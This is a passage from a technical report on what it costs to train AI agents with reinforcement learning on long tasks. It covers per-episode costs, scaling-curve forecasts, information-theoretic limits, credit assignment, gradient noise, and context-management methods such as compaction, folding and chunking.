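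Large companies tend to publish how many chips they used but not for how long. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* lists 512 GPUs for one stage of training on software tasks, which would cost about $1,000 an hour at the same price per GPU. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* mentions thousands of GB200 chips. Neither figure gives a cost per episode.

Published costs also leave out most runs that fail. The reproduction log covers six recipes. The team never started one because it lacked a sandbox service and training data. It abandoned another after agents hung without timing out and GPUs ran out of memory at around step 60. A third recipe compared two methods, but the new method's run crashed at step 23. A fourth worked but took 20 minutes per step, because the agent talked to a simulated customer that ran on a slow outside service. The GPUs that generated the agent's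 text were idle for most of that time.

### Fewer experiments for the same money

Comparing two training methods means paying for several complete runs. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether removing or repairing tasks with faulty tests produces a better agent. They trained three times on the original tasks and three times on the checked tasks, because results vary with the random seed. Each of the six runs had 80 steps of 128 episodes, so the comparison needed 61,440 episodes.

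| Cost per episode | Cost of the comparison | Comparisons for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.03–$0.08 (measured) | $2,000–$4,800 | 200–500 |
| $1.50 (100,000 tokens) | $92,000 | 11 |
| $7.50 (500,000 tokens) | $461,000 | 2 |
| $75 (5 million tokens) | $4.6 million | 0.2 |

Agents trained on the two sets of tasks scored similarly until step 40, so stopping the runs there would have missed the difference. After that, the agents trained on the original tasks got worse, while the others held steady. By step 80 the gap on the 100 development tasks was five points.

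Using one seed would also have been risky. Training on the checked tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks, but results from individual runs overlapped on both. Zhang and colleagues also tested a cheaper remedy, dropping only the tasks that the untrained model never solved. On average, this appeared slightly worse than doing nothing, but leaving out a single run reversed that order.

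Testing the trained model adds to the cost. For every run, Zhang and colleagues tested eight versions of the model four times each on 100 tasks, then tested the best version on two larger sets. Each run therefore used about 6,000 episodes for testing, compared with 10,240 for training. Their published GPU-hours cover only the training.

Shortening the test episodes to save money can hide the effect under study. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares models before and after training under different limits on the number of interactions. The trained models had a substantial advantage when the limit was large. Training mainly improved their ability to recover from errors over a long episode, and a short test leaves little room for such recovery.

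Longer episodes also delay results. At NVIDIA in February 2026, a training step on software tasks took at least 20 minutes, compared with about seven for its other training tasks. At those rates, a run of 80 steps would take about 27 hours instead of nine. Researchers who need one result before designing the next experiment can therefore try fewer ideas in a month, whatever their budget.

### How far a short run predicts a long one

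Researchers could afford more experiments if they could stop each run early and predict the rest. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and found that the success rate on unseen problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

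**success rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^B)**

The ceiling is the rate the method would approach with unlimited training. The midpoint is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The formula shows how someone could choose the wrong method after a short test. Suppose two methods both start at 20% and have a B of 2. Method X has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while method Y has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, X leads by 35% to 24%. They are nearly level at 5,000, and at 10,000 Y leads by 57% to 50%.

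Khatri and colleagues found that small batches looked better early in training, but large ones reached a higher performance ceiling. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 also slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. If the same is true of agents, short experiments will be biased against long episodes.

Fitting the curve can correct for this bias if the training method is stable. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and closely predicted the result at 100,000. With a larger model, they predicted the result at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. Three repeats of a smaller run showed that the estimated ceiling varies by about two percentage points either way, so smaller differences between methods mean little.

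The saving has limits. A fit needs a substantial part of the run, and they usually had to leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early results made the curve unreliable. They narrowed the options with tests of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, then checked the chosen combination in runs of 16,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, which is probably too low for the GB200 chips they used, each of the shorter tests costs at least $7,000. They left multi-turn agents to future research.

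The later paper *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then extends the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute, to test the predictions. These were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning. An S-shaped curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, one run stayed closer to the line and the other levelled off, a difference that could not be predicted from the first 200 steps.

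*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) examines whether language models can forecast training runs from their logs. The best model predicted rewards in reinforcement learning better than any fitted curve, but rewards were still hard to forecast. No method reliably identified failing runs in advance. Most of the runs came from large, well-documented projects, so forecasts for ordinary runs would probably be worse.

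For long agent tasks, a short run is useful for finding crashes, measuring token use and rejecting methods that fail immediately. It is weak evidence about which of two working methods will be better after twice as much training, and even weaker evidence about which will be better after ten times as much.

### Choosing experiments that need less computing

Choosing experiments better could offset part of the rising cost. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as selecting training data. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it on one H100 GPU, and the model uses the result to plan the next. Each attempt can use up to 40 GPU-hours. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each problem serves as the standard.

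The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

If this result carried over to training on long tasks, a laboratory could learn as much from $1 million of experiments as it previously learned from $2.3 million. Lengthening episodes from 500,000 tokens to 5 million cuts the number of comparisons a budget buys tenfold, and the gain would recover less than a quarter of that loss. But this multiplier has doubled about every three months for the best models since December 2025. Two more doublings would bring it to about 9, nearly enough to offset a tenfold rise in cost.

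There is good reason to doubt that it carries over in full. Scoring in TasteVal usually takes under ten minutes and has little random variation, whereas a single run in Zhang and colleagues' study used four to ten times the whole TasteVal budget. A model with 40 GPU-hours can try many small ideas and learn from each. With long agent tasks, it might have to choose one or two experiments and wait days for the results.

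When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, a weakness that matters for reinforcement learning. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. In Zhang and colleagues' study, failing to repeat experiments could have led to the wrong conclusion about the cheaper remedy.

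### Errors that most distort an estimate

The sizes below come from the examples in this section, so other runs will give different factors.

| Check for this error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Using the number of episodes in a whole run as the number per task | More than 1,000 times too high in Mehta and colleagues' run |
| Charging the output price for every token the model processes, including rereading | About 43 times too high for a 500,000-token transcript |
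| Assuming groups of 64 when the run uses groups of 8 | 8 times too high per task |
| Budgeting for one run when the question needs two methods and three seeds | 6 times too low, before any testing |
| Using the untrained model's episode length when tool calls grow from 20 to 51 | About 4 times too low by the end of the run |
| Treating the list price as the developer's own computing cost | Roughly 3 to 7 times too high for a developer with a large markup |
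| Leaving out rereading | About 3 times too low at 500,000 tokens, negligible at 100,000 |
| Counting only the episodes that reach the weight update | Up to about 2.5 times too low if 60% are discarded and cost as much as the rest |
| Leaving out test episodes | About 1.6 times too low if they cost as much as training episodes |

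## What a model learns from fewer, longer episodes

At the prices Erdil and colleagues assumed, $1 million buys about 667,000 episodes of 100,000 tokens or 13,000 episodes of 5 million tokens. With a pass-or-fail reward, each episode produces one result, however long it is. A developer who moves to longer tasks on the same budget gets far fewer results, and it is harder to tell from each one which actions were good.

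### Ord's information argument

Toby Ord quantifies this problem in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an October 2025 essay on Oxford AIGI's website. He compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and concludes that reinforcement learning gives the model far less to learn from per unit of computing.

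His first premise is that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a result is:

**bits per episode = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)**

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Bits in a step of 128 episodes | Cost per bit at $7.50 per episode |
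|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 128 | $7.50 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 60 | $16 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 10 | $93 |

A failure provides little information when the model fails 99 times in 100. The formula is symmetrical, so an episode also provides only 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 99% of the time. Ord points out that this could make it slow to train a model to the reliability that many practical uses require.

DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and a later version used 23,000. At more than 10,000 tokens per episode, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. For agents, METR allowed o3 16 million tokens on each task. Ord guesses that about 1 million of these would be output, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

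In pre-training, by contrast, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already predict much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information. As a check, he estimates that GPT-4's weights could store about 30 trillion bits and that its training data had about 10 trillion tokens, which also comes to 3 bits per token.

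Dividing 3 bits by these two figures gives ratios of about 30,000 and 3 million. Ord puts the overall loss at a factor of 1,000 to 1 million. The gap in dollars may be larger, because generating a token costs more than processing an existing one.

### What a bit is worth

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. He also accepts that some information is more useful than the rest. The exact wording of a hasty internet comment is nearly useless, for example, while the result of an attempt always matters for the task.

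Experiments suggest this difference in value is very large. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems but let only 13 numbers change, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, whereas imitating written solutions with the same 13 numbers raised it to only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation doesn't show a model which features of a solution matter, so the model has to store them all. With rewards, the useful features correlate with success and the rest average out over repeated attempts.

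Larger training runs also used little information by this measure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. At one bit per episode, its rewards would total less than a megabyte.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative reply to arguments like Ord's, gives a similar explanation for why reinforcement learning works. It argues that the few bits a model gets from reinforcement learning all concern the goal, while most of what it learns in pre-training has nothing to do with any particular task. Counting bits alone would favor training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, since this gives a signal on every token, but the essay points out that this works less well than reinforcement learning on the same kind of attempts.

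But a few bits are enough only when the model can already almost do the task. The same essay argues that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, and that developers increasingly train models on agent-like text first so that some episodes succeed. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates, and they note that the model they used may have seen similar problems during pre-training. Their 208 bits are therefore weak evidence of how much a model has to learn to complete a work week of software development.

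Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in depth. He expects the shortage of information to mean that models gain fewer abilities beyond those they were trained for. If he is right, a developer would need tasks from every field in which it wants the model to improve, which would increase the number of episodes.

Partial credit lets a reward carry more information than a single pass or fail. The feature that Kimi K2.7 Code almost completed had 137 tests. A reward based on how many of them pass can take 138 values, so it can carry up to about 7 bits. Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits from such a score. Tests also often pass or fail together, so the score carries less information than the maximum.

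The comparison with pre-training is the weakest part of the argument, because the two kinds of bits differ so much in value. Comparing short episodes with long ones is fairer. On a fixed budget, episodes ten times as long produce a tenth as many results. Longer episodes can still be the better use of that budget if they teach a skill that short tasks cannot, such as recovering from a mistake made hours earlier.

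### Finding the actions that earned the reward

Suppose an agent runs the wrong command at turn 3 of a 64-turn episode, then works sensibly until it fails. The usual group method gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so it discourages the sensible actions as much as the mistake. Working out which actions deserve the reward or the blame is called credit assignment. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for doing this, gives typical sizes for the problem:

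| Kind of task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000 to over 30,000 |
| Simulated shopping and household tasks | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench) | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1 million |

The group method works because good actions appear more often in successful episodes, but this pattern can take many episodes to emerge. Suppose reading the existing tests before editing raises an agent's chance of success from 45% to 55%, and the agent does this in half its episodes. In a group of 16, the expected difference is less than one success, which chance can easily hide. The difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 400 episodes. Training can collect those episodes across many tasks, provided the habit helps in all of them.

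In mathematics, a trainer can better judge the steps in a solution by restarting from the middle several times and counting how often the model succeeds. Restarting an agent is harder. Zhang notes that a web page may have changed or an outside service may fail the second time, and every restart means paying for the rest of the episode again. The agent's transcript may not show whether a step was good either, because a search that found nothing may still have been the best choice given what the agent knew.

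Scoring individual steps can even make training worse when there are few episodes. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) found that actions the agent rarely took received too much credit when they happened to precede a success. Correcting for this raised a small model's success rate by 5.2 and 7.3 percentage points on two benchmarks. Developers who run fewer episodes because each one costs more are more likely to have this problem.

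### How noise grows with episode length

Chance results make each weight update noisy. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, explain why longer episodes make the problem worse. The basic update from one episode is the reward multiplied by a sum with one term for each token the model wrote. Each term is partly random, so the variance of the sum grows with the number of tokens, as in a random walk. Averaging over a batch reduces it:

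**variance of the update ≈ constant × tokens written per episode ÷ episodes in the batch**

If episodes become ten times as long on the same token budget, the batch has a tenth as many episodes, each with ten times the variance, so the variance of the update rises a hundredfold. To bring it back to its old level, the developer would need ten times as many episodes as the original batch had, each costing at least ten times as much.

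An older experiment suggests a smaller penalty. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained small networks to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward for each correct label. They then made credit assignment artificially harder by having the algorithm attribute each reward to earlier labels as well, over a horizon of up to 256 steps. Their theory predicted the number of actions needed to reach a given accuracy:

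**actions needed = A + B × horizon**

A is the number of actions the task would require with perfect credit assignment, and B × horizon is the number added by imperfect credit assignment. The results at 99% accuracy followed this line closely, though less so for short horizons and larger networks. A longer horizon adds little while A is the larger term, but doubling the horizon almost doubles the number of actions once B × horizon is much larger than A.

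This formula counts actions, and an episode ten times as long contains ten times as many. At long horizons, the network would therefore need about the same number of episodes as before, and the total cost would rise about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. This is because the network practises the same skill at every step of the digit task. If each turn of a task requires a different kind of decision, a longer episode gives no extra practice at any of them, and the cost increase gets closer to a hundredfold. Software work probably falls in between, since an agent reads error messages dozens of times in an episode but may choose the overall design only once.

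These models are simplified, and Zhang warns that length alone doesn't determine the noise. The noise also depends on how confident the AI model is. By Li and colleagues' measure, choosing between two equally likely tokens adds 0.5 to an episode's noise. When one token has a 99% probability and the only alternative has 1%, choosing the likely token adds just 0.0002. Long stretches of routine code therefore cost money but add little noise. Choosing the unlikely token adds 1.96. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) also identifies rare actions as a source of very large updates, which make training on long interactions unstable.

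Enough noise can ruin a training run. Li and colleagues observed models that improved for hundreds of steps until the size of the update suddenly jumped and their scores collapsed. Some of the noise is avoidable. With a better way of calculating advantages, groups of four matched the results of groups of 32. The tests used reasoning problems, some with tools, so the size of the gain on day-long agent tasks is unknown.

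### Cotra's effective horizon length

The idea that longer tasks require more training was central to Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her estimate rose in proportion to the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI describes as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to a model makes it better or worse.

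The choice of horizon can greatly change such an estimate. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by a researcher at Epoch AI, compares balancing a pole, where feedback arrives in under a second, with running a company, where it can take months or years. The second horizon is up to 100 million times as long as the first. Taken literally, the rule would require a proportional increase in computation to train a model of the same size to run a company.

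The review tentatively concluded that the rule is not practical for forecasting. Horizons are hard to measure, and developers can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones. Language models are already trained this way, because pre-training gives feedback on every token. Hilton and colleagues presented their formula as a refinement of Cotra's idea, with the fixed amount A added. They did not know whether A is negligible for any realistic task.

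Cotra's forecast put the median date for such an AI in the 2050s, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to underestimating growth in effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by gains from better methods). Cotra's report and a later version of the model projected growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual figure was 10.7-fold, mainly because methods improved much faster than expected. The choice of horizon mattered little, since the forecast averaged over short, medium and long horizons, and a middle value alone gives almost the same date.

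This history is consistent with the link between task length and training cost. METR's longest horizon rose nearly 700-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 hours in November 2026. Effective computing would grow by that much in under three years at a rate of 10.7-fold a year. Developers could therefore have had enough of it even if the amount needed for training had risen in direct proportion to the horizon.

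### The delay that money does not remove

A developer can pay to run more episodes at once, but must wait for each one to finish before learning its result. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman on training agents for work that lasts a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." Running 1,000 month-long episodes in parallel would provide up to 1,000 bits a month. But the model would still get only one update a month if each update required completed episodes from the latest version.

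The table shows how long a run would take under that condition, ignoring update time. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* associates strong gains with as few as about 10 steps. Mehta and colleagues' run took 108 steps and, according to Thinking Machines, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's took 10,400.

| Running time of an episode | 10 steps | 108 steps | 10,400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
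| 20 minutes | 3 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |
| 90 minutes | 15 hours | 7 days | 1.8 years |
| 1 day | 10 days | 3.5 months | 28 years |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 2 years | 199 years |

An agent that works five times as fast as a person finishes a 40-hour task in eight hours, so 108 steps take 36 days. Faster chips would shorten that, but not by much if the agent has to wait for something outside the model, such as a laboratory experiment or a customer's reply.

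Larger batches make each update less noisy, so a run may need fewer updates, but the benefit shrinks once the noise is low. Asynchronous training, which GLM-5's developers use, updates the model without waiting for all episodes to finish. But if episodes last a day and the model is updated every hour, the model will be 24 versions newer by the time an episode ends. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes language models as unusually sensitive to old episodes, which can stall or destabilise training. The algorithm's tolerance for old episodes therefore limits how often the developer can update the model.

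### The return on more training

If a model learns little from each episode, large increases in training should bring modest gains. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord tried to measure these gains using charts that OpenAI had published. He compared them with the gains from increasing inference, the computing a model uses when it answers a question.

The first pair of charts shows the scores of OpenAI's o1 model on AIME. With 100 times as much inference, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or roughly half as far. Both lines are nearly straight when the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so Ord extended the training line and found that a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. In general:

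**equivalent rise in inference ≈ √(rise in reinforcement learning)**

Later charts fit this rule. As training increased by four orders of magnitude, from o1 through o3, scores on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, close to the √10-fold reduction that the rule predicts.

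Longer episodes might explain part of this poor return. If episodes lengthen in proportion to the number already run, total tokens grow with the square of the number of episodes. A developer who spends 100 times as much then gets only ten times as many episodes. OpenAI's charts don't give episode lengths, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

Ord argues that early gains required little extra computation only because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the total. Increasing it tenfold might raise total training computation from 1.01 times the amount used for pre-training to 1.1 times. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training computation by 5.5. In November 2025, he expected another jump or two in reasoning ability before further scaling required a large increase in total computation. METR's longest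 horizon has since risen from about five hours to about 40, but better methods, more inference and larger budgets could all have contributed, so the rise does not test his estimate.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that spending on inference is often more efficient when a model can already do a task, but objects that he read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. Ord's paper partly answers this with a labelled version of the o1 charts, which confirms that each covers a 100-fold range. There are still only a few points, all from one company's models.

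Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. It cites a comparison in which one method's scores rose more than twice as steeply as another's, though the comparison used much less computing than OpenAI did. If a better method doubled the slope in Ord's charts, matching a 100-fold rise in inference would take 100 times as much training instead of 10,000. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI adds that training lets models do some tasks they couldn't do with any amount of inference, so a ratio between the two is meaningless for those tasks.

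The 10,000-fold figure therefore roughly describes how OpenAI's early reasoning models improved at competition mathematics. A developer planning to train agents on long tasks should measure the slope on its own tasks, since a twofold difference in the slope changes the required computing a hundredfold.

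## Ways to train for long tasks at lower cost per episode

A developer who can't afford enough long episodes can make each one cheaper or train for long tasks without running them from start to finish. Cheaper episodes are the safer choice, because the model still practises the whole task. Avoiding full-length episodes can save far more, but it works only if the model can apply what it learns to tasks longer than those it trained on.

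### Summarising the context

Compaction stops the cost of rereading the context from growing with the square of the number of turns. When the context reaches a set length, the model summarizes its work so far, and the system deletes everything except the original instructions and the summary.

If each turn adds b tokens, an agent without compaction rereads about b × T² ÷ 2 tokens over T turns. If it compacts its context every k turns, the total becomes:

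**tokens reread with compaction ≈ (b × k ÷ 2 + summary length) × T**

This total grows in proportion to T, because the average context stays the same size however long the episode lasts. The table applies this to the earlier Kimi K3 example, in which each turn adds 2,000 tokens. Its figures are for a 10,000-token summary every 50 turns and include the cost of writing and reading the summaries.

| Turns | Without compaction | With compaction |
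|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.34 | $1.34 |
| 100 | $4.17 | $3.03 |
| 200 | $14.34 | $6.42 |
| 400 | $52.68 | $13.20 |
| 800 | $201.36 | $26.76 |

With compaction, doubling the number of turns roughly doubles the cost. But a summary may leave out something the agent needs later. The agent can look the fact up again for a few cents if it notices the omission, but otherwise the whole episode may fail.

Suppose the 400-turn agent succeeds half the time with its full transcript, so each success costs about $105. Compaction would still be cheaper per success unless it cut the success rate below 12.5%. The agent writes seven summaries in an episode of that length, so the full transcript would be cheaper per success only if each summary had more than an 18% chance of losing something essential.

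*Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to write better summaries. Its method, SUPO, treats a summary as one more action, so each update makes the summaries that preceded a success more likely. In one task, an agent had to compare students' heights pair by pair. Before training, its summary recorded a count of 28 pairs but not which pairs it had compared, so it could not continue. After training, it recorded the last pair compared. In a search task, the agent found the article it needed both before and after training, but only the trained agent's summary kept the three names that included the answer.

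SUPO was tested on CodeGym, where an agent solves programming puzzles by calling supplied functions, and on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents. On CodeGym, SUPO agents with a context of 4,000 tokens and up to seven summaries solved 47.7% of test problems, while agents with an ordinary 32,000-token context solved 44.5%. The difference is only four problems out of 128, but SUPO's context was one-eighth as long. On BrowseComp-Plus, SUPO scored 53% and the ordinary agent 39%, though the SUPO agent could also use three times as much text in total.

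Learned summaries can make training unstable. What an agent reads after it acts normally comes from the environment, but with compaction a large part of it is the model's own summary, so each weight update also changes the situations in which the model has to act. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calculates the update separately for summaries and for other actions, and adds a term that keeps behaviour consistent with what the model would do given the full context. It also trains on only some segments of each episode, and reports stable training that runs 5.19 times as fast.

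Weak models may gain little from these methods. *ACM* (2026) proposes another way for agents to manage context. It concludes from a case study of a 4-billion-parameter model that the benefit is measurable only once a model can sustain long episodes on hard tasks.

### Folding away finished sub-tasks

Summarizing the context only when it is full may interrupt the agent partway through a step. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) let the agent choose when to condense its context. The agent opens a branch with its own instructions for a sub-task, such as finding where the code defines a function. When it finishes, it returns a short message to the main thread, and the system removes the rest of the branch from the context. The system also rolls the key-value cache back to the point where the branch began, so it doesn't have to process the main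 thread again.

They trained the same 36-billion-parameter model in several ways. Apart from the first row, all the agents could use about 327,000 tokens in total.

| Agent after training | Context at any one time | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified | Tool calls per SWE-bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, short limit | 32,000 | 44.6% | 48.0% | 28 |
| Full transcript, long limit | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% | 55 |
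| Summaries when full | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% | 75 |
| Folding, rewarded only for success | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% | 80 |
| Folding, with extra penalties | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% | 97 |

The agent that wrote summaries scored slightly below the one that kept everything when both had the same total amount of text, so much of SUPO's 14-point gain on BrowseComp-Plus probably came from the extra text its agent could use. Folding with penalties did at least as well as keeping the full transcript while using a tenth of the context. It led by 12 questions out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus and three tasks out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, so only the BrowseComp-Plus result suggests a real advantage.

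When Sun and colleagues rewarded only success, agents did too much work in the main thread or stayed in a branch after finishing its sub-task. The share of SWE-bench episodes that finished within the context limit fell from 78% to 61% during training. The share rose to 96% when they added penalties for failed tool calls, branches that strayed from their instructions, and tokens in the main thread once it had filled half the context.

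The folding agent also made 74% more tool calls on SWE-bench Verified than the agent with the long transcript, so an estimate of the saving based on context length alone will be too high. Sun and colleagues report that training steps were faster with folding than with the long transcript, but their generation times for folding cover only the main thread.

### Cutting episodes into fixed-size chunks

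A simpler method keeps a fixed amount of recent text and deletes the rest. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues tested this on mathematical reasoning without tools in *The Markovian Thinker* (2025). The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens. The system then clears the context, restores the question and the last 4,000 tokens, and lets the model continue. The system doesn't ask for a summary, but the model learns to put the information it will need near the end of each chunk, because earlier text is deleted.

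With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a total of 24,000 tokens, training with chunked reasoning matched or beat ordinary training on mathematics. Each step took 215 seconds instead of 249. The saving was small because the system processes half of each chunk again at the start of the next. Below about 32,000 tokens, chunking can require more computation than ordinary reasoning. When reasoning averages about 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months of one H100 GPU's time instead of 27, or about $10,000 instead of $39,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

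Chunking fails when the model has to remember more than the carried text can hold. Aghajohari and colleagues gave two larger models, without special training, crossword puzzles in which earlier answers constrain later ones. With chunking, the models did about as well as usual on 7-by-7 grids but worse on 14-by-14 grids. Agents would often have the same problem, because 8,000 tokens covers only four turns in the Kimi K3 example and may not hold one large source file.

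RC3 (Rollout Chunking with Context Compression) adapts the idea to agents that search the web. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that tool results, mostly web pages and search listings, made up over 70% of the tokens in these episodes. They argue that an agent rarely needs the original page again because it has already written the useful parts into its reasoning. RC3 therefore splits each training episode into chunks. At each boundary, it keeps the question, the agent's initial plan and its last few turns of reasoning, and discards all raw tool results.

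Yang and colleagues report that this nearly matches training with the full 128,000-token context and runs about twice as fast. They also cite a test in which an agent that saw only its last five tool results scored 73.5% on 103 questions, compared with 72.0% when it saw them all. That supports their argument for search tasks, but a programming agent needs the exact text of a file to edit it, and it is unlikely to have copied the whole file into its reasoning.

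RC3 restores the full context when people use the trained model, so the saving applies only to training. The model also has to handle a far longer context than it did in training. SUPO and folding avoid this mismatch because the agent manages its context the same way in training and in use.

### Lengthening episodes in stages

All these methods still run every episode to the end. A developer can also start with a low limit on episode length and raise it as the model improves. This saves money early in training and helps when the model rarely succeeds at long tasks.

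*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) analyses the second benefit in a simplified setting where a task is a chain of steps and the reward depends on getting them all right. The ratio of learning signal to noise is proportional to the number of episodes times the success rate. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, only one episode in 1,024 succeeds. Training on the full task therefore needs a batch that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the developer adds one step at a time and moves on only when the model has mastered it, the batch only has to grow in proportion to the number of steps.

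*AgentGym-RL*, a collection of training environments for agents, compares limits of five and ten interactions per episode in a small test on search tasks. Training with a limit of five was stable, but performance stopped improving. Agents allowed ten interactions from the start explored more, but their training often collapsed into repeated actions. Starting with a low limit and raising it in stages gave the best long-term results. These episodes are very short compared with those of software agents.

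In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with much longer tasks. They trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce the results of published AI research, which can take more than 12 hours per paper. They first trained the model to imitate thousands of transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The transcripts were too long for the model's context, so Liu and colleagues split them into overlapping pieces and started every piece with the part where the agent reads the paper. They then used reinforcement learning with time limits of two, four and six hours.

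| Stage | Average score on PaperBench (20 papers) |
|---|---|
| General training only | 38.6 |
| After imitating long transcripts | 55.9 |
| After training with a 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| After training with a 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| After training with a 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation accounted for 17 of the 24 points gained. It may also be the cheapest part of the method for developers with access to a stronger model, because they pay for that model's transcripts once and can reuse them. But imitation also increased the agent's work per paper from 1.5 hours and 115 turns to 8.9 hours and 733 turns, which makes the later reinforcement learning more expensive.

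With only 20 papers, the gains of one or two points at the shorter limits could be chance. The comparison also has no run that used the six-hour limit from the start, so it cannot show how much the staging itself contributed.

Fixed time limits made most episodes start and stop together, so the scoring system received them all at once while the chips that generate episodes stood idle. Liu and colleagues used the idle chips to start episodes for the next training step, and continued the unfinished ones later.

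Splitting episodes also complicates the calculation of advantages. Liu and colleagues compare each piece with the mean of all the pieces, so an episode that splits into more pieces counts more in the mean. When Lu and colleagues tried a similar calculation in SUPO, the score on BrowseComp-Plus was 49%, versus 53% when they compared whole episodes. The difference is only four questions, but comparing whole episodes is just as easy.

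Staging saves a moderate amount. Running equal numbers of episodes at two, four and six hours costs two-thirds as much as running them all at six hours if cost rises in proportion to time, and about half as much if it rises with the square of time. Episodes in the last stage cost as much as they would without staging. Staging can also lower final performance. Aghajohari and colleagues cite a finding by GLM-4.5's developers that this happened when they limited long reasoning to part of the training. Early stages may teach a model to stop sooner than it should, a habit that later stages then have to undo.

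### Paying for only part of a task

A long task can provide training without a full-length episode if the agent starts partway through or if the developer can score unfinished work.

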